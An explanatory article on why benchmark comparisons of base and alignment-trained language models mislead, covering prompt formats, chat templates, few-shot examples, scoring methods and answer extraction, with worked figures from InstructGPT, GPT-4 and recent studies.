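# Measuring capability loss from alignment: why comparisons of base and aligned models mislead, and how to make them fair

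## What an alignment tax estimate compares

The alignment tax is the capability that a language model loses through alignment training, which teaches it to follow instructions, stick to the truth and decline harmful requests. To estimate the tax, researchers nearly always run a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) on a model from before the training and one from after it, then report the difference in scores. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) warned in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, that developers might not adopt an alignment technique with a high tax.

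Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over an enormous quantity of text. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with whatever tends to follow such a question on a web page. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, a short program and asked what one of the program's lists was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and no answer. They report that it does answer the question in about half of its attempts.

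Post-training is all the training a model receives after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, and continues with preference training, of which the best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rank several outputs, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs with higher predicted rankings. Post-training often also includes training on refusals and other safety behaviour. An aligned model is one that has gone through post-training. Because much of that training has little to do with safety, attributing a capability loss to any one part of it requires further experiments.

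### How each model takes a test

A base model only continues text, so testers have to show it the pattern they want. A few-shot prompt does this by giving several solved examples, then the new question, and stopping where the answer belongs. Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives the customary settings as five examples for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and eight for GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question.

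Aligned models normally take input in a chat template, the format used in their post-training. Its special tokens mark where the system's instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin and end. The model learns to answer the user's message directly, so it rarely needs solved examples. According to Lambert, zero-shot prompts, which contain no such examples, were the norm for post-trained models by early 2025. An evaluator who follows the usual practice for each model therefore gives the base and aligned models different prompts.

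Either model can also write out its reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. A base model will do this if the solved examples do, while many aligned models do it without being asked. Writing out the steps raises scores on mathematics and other multi-step questions. If only one of the two models does so, the gap between their scores partly measures the benefit of written reasoning.

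There are two common ways to score a model's answers. The first is to compare probabilities. For a question with options A to D, a program reads the probability the model assigns to each letter, or to each full answer, and counts the highest as the model's choice. The model generates no text, so a refusal or a chatty preamble cannot affect the result, and a rerun gives the same score. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses this approach to compare 120 pairs of base and aligned models on identical inputs, and measures how well each model's probabilities match the choices people make in strategic games. The second way is to let the model write an answer and then grade it. This is closer to how people use models, and according to Lambert it became standard practice in post-training in about 2024. It requires an answer extractor, a program that finds the final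 answer in the model's text, which can miss a correct answer if it appears in an unexpected place.

### What the subtraction leaves out

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write down the usual definition:

Δtax = Φ(θ_pre; D) − Φ(θ_safe; D)

Here θ stands for a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts; D is the evaluation data and Φ the score. A positive result means that the aligned model scored lower. The trouble is in Φ, which looks like a function of the weights and the test questions alone. Nobody can run a function like that. To get a score, a tester also has to choose a prompt p, sampling settings s (how much randomness, how many attempts, how long an answer may run) and an extractor e. What actually gets computed is

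observed gap = S(θ_base, p₁, s₁, e₁, D) − S(θ_aligned, p₂, s₂, e₂, D)

and the weights are one of four things that can differ between the two terms. Take the prompt alone, and hold the rest fixed. The gap then splits into two parts:

observed gap = [S(θ_base, p₁) − S(θ_aligned, p₁)] + [S(θ_aligned, p₁) − S(θ_aligned, p₂)]

The first bracket compares two models on the same prompt, while the second compares one model on two prompts and so doesn't measure how training changed the weights.

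The second kind of difference can be enormous. Lambert cites a case from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one environment without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-made one, using the same weights. A harness is the loop of prompts, tools and memory that surrounds a model when it works as an agent. This example was picked because it is extreme, but a small fraction of such an effect would be enough to make a tax estimate of three or four points wrong.

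The choice of D matters too. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, with eight solved examples and 20 attempts per question, the base version of Llama-3-70B solved 95.4% and the instruction-tuned version 91.5%, a gap of 3.9 points. On Math-500, a harder set, the paper's 3-billion-parameter Llama went from 29.0% as a base model to 67.2% after instruction tuning, which would be a tax of minus 38 points. A single tax figure can therefore mean little without the settings used to measure it.

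Papers also differ in which model they treat as the one "before" alignment. Sun and colleagues define the tax from a pretrained model, but their experiments start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through their makers' post-training. When they gave the Llama model further preference training for safety, its MMLU score fell from 71.1 to 66.2, and its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 67.3 to 41.2. These drops measure the effect of the extra safety training, not of the original post-training. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses Instruct models as its "base". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) intervenes earlier. It changed the pretraining data, post-trained the resulting models, and found average scores 2 to 4 points lower where the pretraining had included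 alignment material. It kept the temperature (the amount of randomness in sampling) and the few-shot examples the same for every model, which removes two of the extra differences. All three papers refer to a tax on alignment or safety, but their numbers are not comparable with each other or with a base-minus-aligned gap.

### Three things "capability" can mean

A fair comparison also needs a decision about what the score is supposed to stand for. People use "capability" for at least three quantities.

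- **Performance as deployed**: the score with the prompt, template and settings that ordinary users get.
- **Performance under strong elicitation**: the best score a tester can reach without touching the weights, by trying prompts, examples and sampling settings.
- **Potential after task training**: the best score after a small amount of further training on the task.

Suppose a clinic uses a model for dosage sums that take three steps. Preference training has taught the aligned version to keep its replies short, so it gives a figure without showing its working and gets 60 sums in 100 right. The base model, given the worked examples a base model needs, gets 80. When the clinic tells the aligned model to write out its working, it also gets 80. After further training on a few hundred practice sums, both models get 90. Alignment training has lowered this model's deployed performance by 20 points,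 but it has not lowered performance when the model is told to write out its working or after the further training.

Each quantity gives the tester more freedom than the one before it, so apart from noise, a model's score can only rise from the first to the third. But strong elicitation can widen the gap between two models, as it does when solved examples help the base model more than the aligned one.

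Which of the three to measure depends on the claim. A customer choosing between products cares about deployed performance. A claim that alignment training destroyed knowledge requires at least the second quantity, because deployed performance can fall without any loss of knowledge, as it did for the clinic's model, which could clearly still do arithmetic. The third matters when users can fine-tune the model themselves. It is also the hardest to interpret, because with enough training the score reflects what the model learned during fine-tuning more than what it could already do.

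*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a rough test for telling suppressed abilities from erased ones. If careful prompting or a few solved examples bring the ability back, the knowledge was still in the model. The guide uses "alignment tax" only for these recoverable losses, and "catastrophic forgetting" for cases where the base model succeeds and the fine-tuned model fails completely. Sun and colleagues instead treat forgetting as one cause of the tax. To interpret a claim that a method "has no alignment tax," readers therefore need to know which losses it covers.

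### Early measurements

In one of the first attempts to measure the alignment tax, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), the researchers aligned a model using only a prompt, without changing its weights. They wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and a polite, helpful, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and put them before the test question. They measured the tax directly by running the same model with and without this prompt.

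On two tests of writing Python functions, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the two largest, at 13 and 52 billion parameters, did noticeably better. On Lambada, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered performance at every size. Askell and colleagues also trained the model to behave as if the prompt were present, which changes the weights, unlike prompting, and found a similarly small drop on Lambada.

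Askell and colleagues also found that changing the format of the Lambada passages moved accuracy much more than the alignment prompt did, even though the model's grasp of the passages had not changed. The official files contain stray spaces, missing capitals and split words ("did n't"). Other researchers had used a tidied version, and a third version turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions. They hoped the prompt might narrow the difference between formats, but it did not.

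Their comparison had a second limitation, which they disclose. When they added the alignment prompt, they also rephrased each problem as a dialogue. In the coding tests, the assistant began its turn by saying that it had tested the function and knew it was correct. This claim could plausibly steer a model towards better code, so the gain in the large models can only be attributed to the prompt and the rephrasing together.

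InstructGPT was the first prominent case with differently trained weights on the two sides. Ouyang and colleagues compared it with GPT-3, the base model it came from, on a range of public benchmarks. Their appendix gives one plain-text format for each task: an optional instruction, the context, and a space for the answer. They sampled at temperature 0, which means taking the most probable token each time, and cut every output at the first line break. For multiple-choice tasks they compared average log probabilities per token. By later standards this is a tightly matched comparison. They also ran most tasks twice, zero-shot and few-shot, and the two runs tell rather different stories. These are the F1 scores (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) of the 175-billion-parameter models on two reading tests:

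| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.23 | 12.30 |
| DROP | few-shot | 35.27 | 33.34 | 1.93 |
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 64.30 | 59.85 | 4.45 |
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 69.75 | 69.93 | −0.18 |

Adding four solved passages to the prompt removes most of the apparent loss on DROP and all of it on SQuADv2. One possible reason is that the examples show the model that a short phrase is enough, and the scoring rule penalizes extra words. A sample DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that writes "Residents aged 25 to 44 came second" is correct but gets an F1 of only 0.6, because four of its seven words are not in the reference answer.

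The DROP scores also show the effect of mismatched prompts. If GPT-3 gets solved examples and InstructGPT gets only the question, as later became customary, GPT-3 leads by 35.27 − 15.23, or 20 points. If the prompts are swapped, InstructGPT leads by almost 6. The 20-point gap has no single correct breakdown, because the examples helped InstructGPT far more than they helped GPT-3. If the models are compared with solved examples, the change in weights accounts for 1.9 points and the missing examples for 18.1. If they are compared without them, the weights account for 12.3 points and the examples for 7.7.

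Some losses persist even when the prompt changes, which makes them much better candidates for a real tax. InstructGPT's training mixed ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage because an earlier version trained without it had done badly. On SQuADv2, that earlier version trailed GPT-3 by 20.6 points zero-shot and 17.8 few-shot. On a small, 104-question test of working out what a pronoun refers to, its deficit grew from 5.7 points zero-shot to 14.4 few-shot. InstructGPT remained about 3 points behind GPT-3 at translating French into English with a few-shot prompt.

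Ouyang and colleagues also considered the opposite bias. In their main evaluation, people compared the models' outputs on requests that OpenAI's customers had written for InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They therefore also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix designed to make it follow instructions. Two of them competed to find the best prefix, each spending an hour on it. People preferred InstructGPT's output to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time and to prefixed GPT-3's 71% of the time, so two hours of prompt writing removed a good part of the apparent benefit of post-training.

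### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) applies the subtraction to a much stronger model. OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams on GPT-4's base model and on the version after RLHF. The published sample prompt contains solved questions, each with a written explanation, followed by the new question, much like a printed answer key. GPT-4 wrote an explanation at temperature 0.3 and then chose a letter. A base model can easily continue a document like that, so the set-up avoids the worst of the handicap it would face with a bare question.

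The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability".

Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average did. The RLHF model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15. Its score rose from 58.3% to 71.7% in AP Chemistry (AP exams are American college-level tests for school students) and from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad paper. It fell from 90.0% to 76.7% in AP Microeconomics and from 83.3% to 76.7% in AP Macroeconomics. A researcher would have found an alignment tax of 7 to 13 points by testing only economics, or a gain of 12 or 13 points by testing only chemistry.

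Most of these exams are short. AP Microeconomics has 30 multiple-choice questions, so its 13-point drop is a difference of four answers, and the rise in AP Chemistry is eight answers out of 60. The average also weights every exam equally, though one has 25 questions and a medical self-assessment has 1,080. Weighting the exams by the question counts that OpenAI lists elsewhere in the report puts the RLHF model about 0.2 points behind instead of 0.3 ahead. Both differences are effectively zero, so the finding that the average barely moved looks sound for this kind of question and prompt. Of the three quantities above, this result concerns elicited performance, since the prompts included answered example questions, which few people who use a chat model write.

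The GPT-4 report's main exam results come from the RLHF model, but its scores on the standard academic benchmarks, including the widely quoted 86.4% on MMLU, come from the base model. Anyone who tests the chat version of GPT-4 on MMLU and compares the result with the published figure is therefore comparing an aligned model with the base model, possibly without realising it, and with two different prompts.

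OpenAI published no such comparison for free-response questions. It had posed them as simple instructions, and it acknowledged that this probably favours a model that can follow instructions, which made it difficult to compare the two models "on an even footing". The caveat applies to many of the tasks customers use these models for. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests that OpenAI's customers were sending a year earlier, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of them, and classification and question answering about 18%.

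## Few-shot prompts for base models, chat templates for aligned ones

OpenAI's difficulty with free-response questions starts with the prompt. A base model and an aligned model usually receive the same question as different sequences of tokens, and each sequence suits one of the models better than the other.

### One question in two formats

A base model receives the question "What is the capital of Peru?" at the end of a short document that already contains a solved example (real prompts usually have several), while an aligned model receives it inside its chat template. The table below shows both inputs in order for a Llama 3 model. The right-hand column follows the template that *DUET* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, reproduces for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

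| Order | Base model, plain text | Aligned model, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a token that marks the start of the text | the same token |
| 2 | "Question: What is the capital of France?" | three tokens that open the user's turn: a marker, the word "user", another marker |
| 3 | a line break and "Answer: Paris" | a line break and "What is the capital of Peru?" |
| 4 | a blank line and "Question: What is the capital of Peru?" | a marker that ends the turn |
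| 5 | a line break and "Answer:" | three tokens that open the assistant's turn, and a line break |
| Likely next token | " Lima", with a space in front | "Lima" or "The", with no space |

The solved example shows the base model what to write. The prompt in the right-hand column instead uses turn markers, which developers reserve for post-training. If those tokens never occurred in the pretraining text, the base model has learned nothing about what comes after them. It may still answer, because the words "user" and "assistant" remain as clues and the web contains plenty of dialogue. It may also write a second question, or answer and then carry on, because it hasn't been trained to produce the marker that ends a turn.

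An aligned model has the reverse problem with the prompt in the left-hand column. Post-training shaped the replies it gives after an assistant marker, and this prompt has none, so the input is off-distribution, or unlike the data from the latest stage of training. The model probably keeps some of its earlier tendency to continue documents, but most post-training does nothing to maintain it unless the developers mix pretraining text back in, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

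### What an unfamiliar format costs

Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) provides the clearest early figures for aligned models. It compares seven chat models' scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test, with and without their chat templates. All seven scored higher with the template. Zephyr-7b-beta gained the most, 39 points, with a margin of error of 3 or 4 points. IFEval consists entirely of requests to an assistant, so it is probably close to the worst case for an aligned model without its template.

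On other tasks, the template can lower accuracy. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tested prompts for mathematics questions with replies limited to 50 tokens. They gave six Qwen and Llama models a worked example and a question, once as plain text and once inside a chat template, using 200 questions per model. All six models were less accurate with the template. Accuracy fell by half a point for Qwen3-8B, 7.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 39 points for Qwen3-32B.

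Base models also differ in how they respond to templates. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning applied directly to base models, where the base model's starting score is important. Several base models were given 500 mathematics questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response attempted an answer or just continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek base models attempted an answer more often with a template, while Qwen2.5 base models did so every time without one.

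They then ran two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks with four different prompts, always taking the most probable token. The R1 template is a paragraph of ordinary prose that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering. The Qwen template uses that model family's own turn markers and an instruction to reason step by step. These are the average scores:

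| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Depending on the prompt, the same weights score anywhere from 0 to 38, and the usual few-shot prompt produces a much lower score than the bare question. A researcher who used the few-shot prompt would have understated the 7-billion-parameter base model's score by 14 points, and any loss from later training by the same amount. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included question-and-answer text in pretraining, in which case these "base" models had already received something like instruction tuning.

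The choice of template also changes how large the gain from later training appears. With a suitable set of questions, reinforcement learning raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score to about 40%, regardless of the template. That is 32 points above its starting score with the R1 template, but only 7 above its starting score with the bare question. Most of the 32-point gain is the recovery of abilities the model already had but the R1 template had suppressed.

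### Settings inside the template

Saying that a model was tested "with the chat template" also leaves out several smaller choices, most of which evaluation software makes by default. *Chat Templates* documents how lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks, handles them.

A delimiter separates the prompt from the answer. The program uses a space in plain text and nothing with a chat template. This matters because a word with a space before it and the same word without one are different tokens. Suppose a tester scores a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters. After an assistant marker, an aligned model puts nearly all its probability on letters without a space. If the program looks up the letters with a space, it compares four tiny probabilities whose order may have little to do with the model's answer, and it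 reports a score without any error message.

With a template switched on, the program turns each solved example into an earlier exchange, with the question in a user turn and the answer in an assistant turn. A tester can instead put all the examples into a single user message. Westerhoff and colleagues tested both arrangements on Qwen3-32B. The model got 1% right when the solved example and the question shared one message, and 51.4% when the example was an earlier exchange, which beat every plain-text prompt they tried. The two tests also differed in wording, grading program and number of questions, so the arrangement may not account for the whole difference. But an earlier exchange gives the model what looks like its own reply to imitate. Here that reply was a bare answer, which fits into 50 tokens, whereas written reasoning does not.

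**System messages.** Many templates have a slot for a system message, which gives general instructions before the conversation, and some insert default text when the tester leaves it empty. The code that Westerhoff and colleagues set out to reproduce adds a system message for Qwen2.5 models but not for Qwen3-8B, so any comparison between them in "chat format" includes a difference in instructions.

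Using a chat template can accidentally give a model two start tokens. Many models receive a special token at the start of every text, and in the formatted examples that Hugging Face prints, the template has already supplied it. The tokenizer, which converts the text into tokens, often adds another by default. Unless someone turns this off, the prompt begins in a way that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. The printed prompt doesn't show the duplicate, so a tester has to check the first few token numbers to find it.

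The evaluation program can write the first words of the assistant's turn, such as "The answer is", and let the model continue. When Westerhoff and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B, its accuracy rose from 5.1% to 31.6%, mainly because its answers were now in a format the grading program could read.

A prompt can also have the right markers and still differ from what the model normally receives. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) criticizes the harness's chat version of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, for this. The user's message ends with "Answer: Let's think step by step", a phrase left over from prompts for base models. Qwen models reason between two special markers of their own, and this prompt leaves no place for them. The resulting score would appear in a results table as the aligned model's native performance, although no Qwen user would normally write such a message.

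A model can come with a chat template without having been trained on it. The Qwen3 base models in *DUET* ship with one, so software will apply it to them without raising an error.

### Four cells

Testers may change the wording of the question along with the format: in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), base models get a statement to complete and instruction-tuned models a direct question. To find out how much of a gap comes from the format, a tester can run both models in both formats. This gives four scores. Here is a hypothetical case, in percent correct, with the same questions and the same solved examples in every cell:

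| | Plain text | Chat template | Effect of the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70 | 58 | −12 |
| Aligned model | 60 | 68 | +8 |
| Base minus aligned | 10 | −10 | |

Anyone who wants to report an alignment tax can now choose among three numbers.

- **Native formats**: 70 − 68 = 2, a loss of 2 points.
- **Both in plain text**: 70 − 60 = 10, a loss of 10 points.
- **Both in the chat template**: 58 − 68 = −10, a gain of 10 points.

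All three gaps are calculated correctly, and they differ only because the template changes each model's score. The template raises the aligned model's score by 8 points, so the native gap is 8 points smaller than the plain-text gap. It lowers the base model's score by 12 points, so the native gap is 12 points larger than the chat gap. The plain-text gap is therefore 20 points larger than the chat gap.

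The native contrast measures performance as deployed, which suits a developer choosing which model to build on. It cannot show what happened to the weights, because a convenient format can make up for a large loss and leave only a small gap.

The plain-text comparison gives both models the same input, so any difference in score must come from the weights. But it measures the ability to do the task as a continuation of a document. An aligned model may score lower because it has become worse at handling that format, even if its arithmetic is unchanged. The comparison therefore tends to overstate the capability loss from alignment.

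Putting both models in the chat template also isolates the effect of the weights, but the bias now favors the aligned model. Part of its 10-point lead comes from having learned what the turn markers mean, which is a real effect of post-training but not what most people would call a capability. Readers who see only this comparison could easily miss a capability loss from alignment.

*LLM DNA* (2025), which describes a method for working out which models descend from which, argues that leaving out the chat template is the fair choice. Doing so raised the method's accuracy by 1 to 3%. That is a good reason to use plain text for detecting related models, since a shared format makes them look more alike, but it doesn't show that plain text brings out each model's abilities equally well. Averaging the two matched contrasts doesn't produce a neutral figure either. In the example, the average is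 zero, which isn't the result in either format and hides the 20-point difference between them.

If all three contrasts point the same way, format is unlikely to explain the direction of the result. If they disagree, as they do here, a single number can't summarize the effect of alignment training. The report should say that it made the model worse at continuing documents and better at answering in chat.

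The four cells separate the effect of the weights from that of the template only if everything else is held constant. When the base model gets eight solved examples and the aligned model gets none, the native contrast also includes the effect of the examples, which raised InstructGPT's score on DROP by 18 points. Separating that effect too requires eight cells, one for each combination of model, format, and examples present or absent. Many closed models are available only through an interface that accepts a list of chat messages, so the plain-text cell stays empty, and the harness can't run probability-scored tasks such as MMLU through such an interface.

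Real four-cell data are uncommon but do exist. *As a Language Model* (2026) switches the template on and off for base and instruction-tuned models to study how models refer to themselves. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, used 5,120 pairs of responses, one of which people or other judges had preferred, and counted how often a model assigned the preferred response a higher average probability per token. This is a measure of agreement with preferences rather than of capability, but it shows how the cells behave. The figures are percentages of pairs:

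| Qwen2.5 model | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 69.28 | 68.89 |
| 3B Instruct | 72.32 | 77.17 |
| 7B base | 72.62 | 73.24 |
| 7B Instruct | 77.05 | 77.83 |

The instruction-tuned model leads in both formats at both sizes, but the size of its lead can depend on the format. For the 3-billion-parameter pair, the lead grows from 3.0 points in plain text to 8.3 in chat, while for the 7-billion pair it hardly changes. Li also measured the size of the probability differences, and by that measure the 7-billion pair's gap tripled with the chat template, from 0.15 to 0.47. So even for one pair of models, the format can have a negligible effect on one measure and a large effect on another. The template changed both base models' scores by less than a point, which fits the suspicion that Qwen base models' training data included chat-like text.

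### 120 model pairs predicting human decisions

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, by Eilam Shapira, Moshe Tennenholtz and Roi Reichart, reports a much larger study with all four cells. It compares 120 pairs of models from 23 families on how well they predict 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In bargaining (1,788 decisions), a player accepts or rejects a proposed division of money. In persuasion (3,180), a buyer decides whether to believe a seller who profits from every sale. In negotiation (1,182), the players haggle over a price. The other 3,900 decisions come from repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, in which each player chooses between two moves. The opponents were language models, although the players did not know this for certain.

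For each decision, a model received the rules and history of the game, followed by a data record that stopped where the decision belonged. A program read the model's probability for each possible decision word and rescaled these probabilities to sum to one. A model's score was the correlation between its predicted probabilities and what people did. The model with the higher score won the comparison for that pair of models and type of game.

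With each model in its native format, base models won 213 comparisons and aligned models won 22. Base models led in every type of game: 75 to 4 in bargaining, 32 to 4 in persuasion, 25 to 1 in negotiation and 81 to 13 in the repeated two-move games. They won 91% of comparisons in native formats, 83% when both models used plain text and 84% when both used the aligned model's chat template. The mismatch in format may have enlarged the base models' lead, but it did not create it. Unlike in the hypothetical example, the answer did not flip between plain text and chat.

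Aligned models did win on games that people play only once, where they were ahead in 57 of 71 pairs and on all 12 types of game. They also won 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries. In the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history, aligned models led by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models led by 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

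This reversal is better evidence about format than the matched comparisons. The bargaining prompt has the same layout in rounds one and two, with more history in the second, so a constant handicap from the template can't explain why the lead passes from one type of model to the other. The reversal also counts against a general loss of ability, which ought to appear in one-shot games too. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment moves a model's predictions towards what people ought to do by the standards of game theory or good manners. This improves predictions where people behave roughly that way and worsens them where people bluff and retaliate. In one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution, with an average correlation of 0.41 against 0.28 for base models.

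Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair of models from a type of game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, or if both models' correlations with human choices fell below 0.3. In native formats, 235 of 480 possible comparisons remained. When both models get a chat template, the 80% rule removes the base models that the unfamiliar markers disturb most. The matched-chat ratio of 5.3 to 1 therefore applies only to base models that can cope with the template, so it can't show that templates are harmless to base models in general.

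The same applies to their tests of prompt wording. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten versions of the prompt. Four other versions dropped out. In two of those, a looser ending replaced the data record, and the base models' probability on the decision words fell from about 90% to below 10%. Win counts also don't reflect the size of each win, and models from one family are not independent tests. These limitations don't seem enough to overturn a five-to-one majority that reverses where predicted.

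### The missing cells in *The Alignment Paradox*

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also tries to separate the effect of the weights from that of the format, with a less complete design. Huang, Li and colleagues asked base and aligned models 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability per token of at least 95%. Across five model pairs, aligned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as base models. To test whether the chat template was responsible, the researchers compared three conditions on three pairs.

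| Condition | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, few-shot plain text | 63 | 18 | 92 |
| Aligned model, chat template | 1,630 | 637 | 924 |
| Aligned model, bare plain text | 864 | 108 | 378 |

Even without the template, the aligned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence.

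The same counts support a different reading, that format accounts for more of the aligned models' excess confident errors than weights do in two of the three pairs. For Mistral-7B, the aligned model in its template made 1,567 more confident errors than the base model, and removing the template eliminated 766 of them, or 49%. The corresponding shares are 85% for LLaMA-3-8B and 66% for Qwen3-8B.

Neither reading is safe, because the prompts differ in more than the template. Huang and colleagues describe the bare prompt as identical to the base model's, but the prompts they print differ. The base model gets an instruction to reply with only the name of the entity, then two solved examples, then the question. The chat prompt has the instruction but no examples, and the bare prompt has neither. Switching from the chat prompt to the bare one therefore removes the instruction along with the template,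 and comparing the base model with the aligned model on the bare prompt also compares a few-shot prompt with a zero-shot one.

It is hard to say which way this pushes the result. Without the instruction, an aligned model may reply in a full sentence, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official" pull the average probability per token below 95%. Huang and colleagues make this point about another model in the same paper. Longer answers could therefore explain some of the template's apparent effect, in which case the weights would account for a larger share of the result. Running the aligned model on the base model's exact few-shot prompt, and the base model inside the chat template, would settle much of this.

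The paper's accuracy figures are also too inconsistent to give an estimate of the alignment tax. In the main results, Mistral-7B falls about 11 points after alignment, from 52.3% to 41.6%. In the breakdown by benchmark, the same pair of models rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on one set of questions and from 45.1% to 59.6% on the other. Weighted by the number of questions, that is a gain of about 12 points, from 36% to 48%. The headline ratios vary too. Confident errors for Qwen3-8B rise 35-fold in the main results but 10-fold in the template experiment. The finding that alignment makes these models more confident in wrong answers looks well supported, since it holds in every condition, but it remains unclear how much of the increase comes from the weights.

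### When matching the format is not enough

A mismatch in format also distorts measurements that don't require the model to generate an answer. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compares activations, the lists of several thousand numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Subtracting a base model's activations from the aligned model's on each of 200 harmful requests gives a matrix that describes what alignment changed. The matrix's effective rank is the number of independent directions needed to capture 95% of the variation. A low effective rank means that alignment moved the activations in only a few directions.

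The usual procedure, called the native contrast in the four-cell scheme, gives the aligned model its chat template and the base model raw text. When Nakamura put both models in the same template, the effective rank fell by a factor of 3.9 for Llama-3.1-8B (from about 46 directions to 12), 2.0 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.2 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The native contrast made alignment look like a much more diffuse change than it did under matched formatting.

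The effective rank can mislead because one direction, the average shift shared by all the prompts, dominates the matched matrix. Removing that average raises the effective rank to between 76 and 80 for all three models.

This shared shift is also why matching the template did not solve a second problem. Earlier researchers had found a "refusal direction", the difference between an aligned model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests, and had shown that removing it stops the model from refusing. The main direction of change in Nakamura's matrix ought to resemble it. Nakamura measured the resemblance by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated:

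| Model | Native formats | Same template | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Using the same template for both models changed almost nothing. Only the aligned model has learned to process a chat template, so the two models respond differently to its markers, whatever the request. To remove this effect, Nakamura also ran both models on 200 harmless factual questions in the same format and subtracted the average shift on those from the shift on the harmful requests, a method called difference-in-differences. The refusal direction emerged only after this subtraction, clearly for Llama and Gemma and moderately for Qwen.

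The same subtraction can work on benchmark scores. In the earlier hypothetical, the aligned model trails the base model by 10 points in plain text. Suppose the tester adds a control test with the same layout and the same solved examples, but with questions easy enough that both models must have the ability to answer them, such as copying a given word from the prompt. If the aligned model trails by 7 points there too, those 7 points presumably come from the format, and the other 3 may reflect a real loss on the task. This calculation assumes that the format lowers the aligned model's score equally on both tests. If plain text disturbs an aligned model more during a long calculation than during copying, some of the remaining 3 points are also due to the format.

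## How the answer is read out of the model's text

Two models can give the same answer and get different scores if the scoring program recognizes only one model's answer format. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Asked for a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning ended with `\boxed{B}`, a LaTeX command that draws a box around the answer. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that searches only for `\boxed{}` marks the base model wrong.

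Every scoring method has some blind spot like this, and under-reads a model when it gives a score lower than the model's answers deserve.

| Method | What the program looks at | Which model it tends to under-read |
|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | how likely the model is to continue with the full text of each option | probably the aligned model, which rarely replies with the bare text of an option |
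| First-token choice | the probability of each option letter as the first token of the reply | the aligned model, if it opens with "Sure" or "The answer" |
| Pattern matching | the written reply, searched for phrases such as "the answer is" | whichever model words or places its answer differently, often the base model |
| Symbolic equivalence checker | an extracted formula, compared with the reference as mathematics, so that 1/2 matches 0.5 | whichever model uses notation that the checker can't parse |
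| Model grader | the whole reply, which a second language model judges | probably the base model, if it answers and then carries on into new questions |

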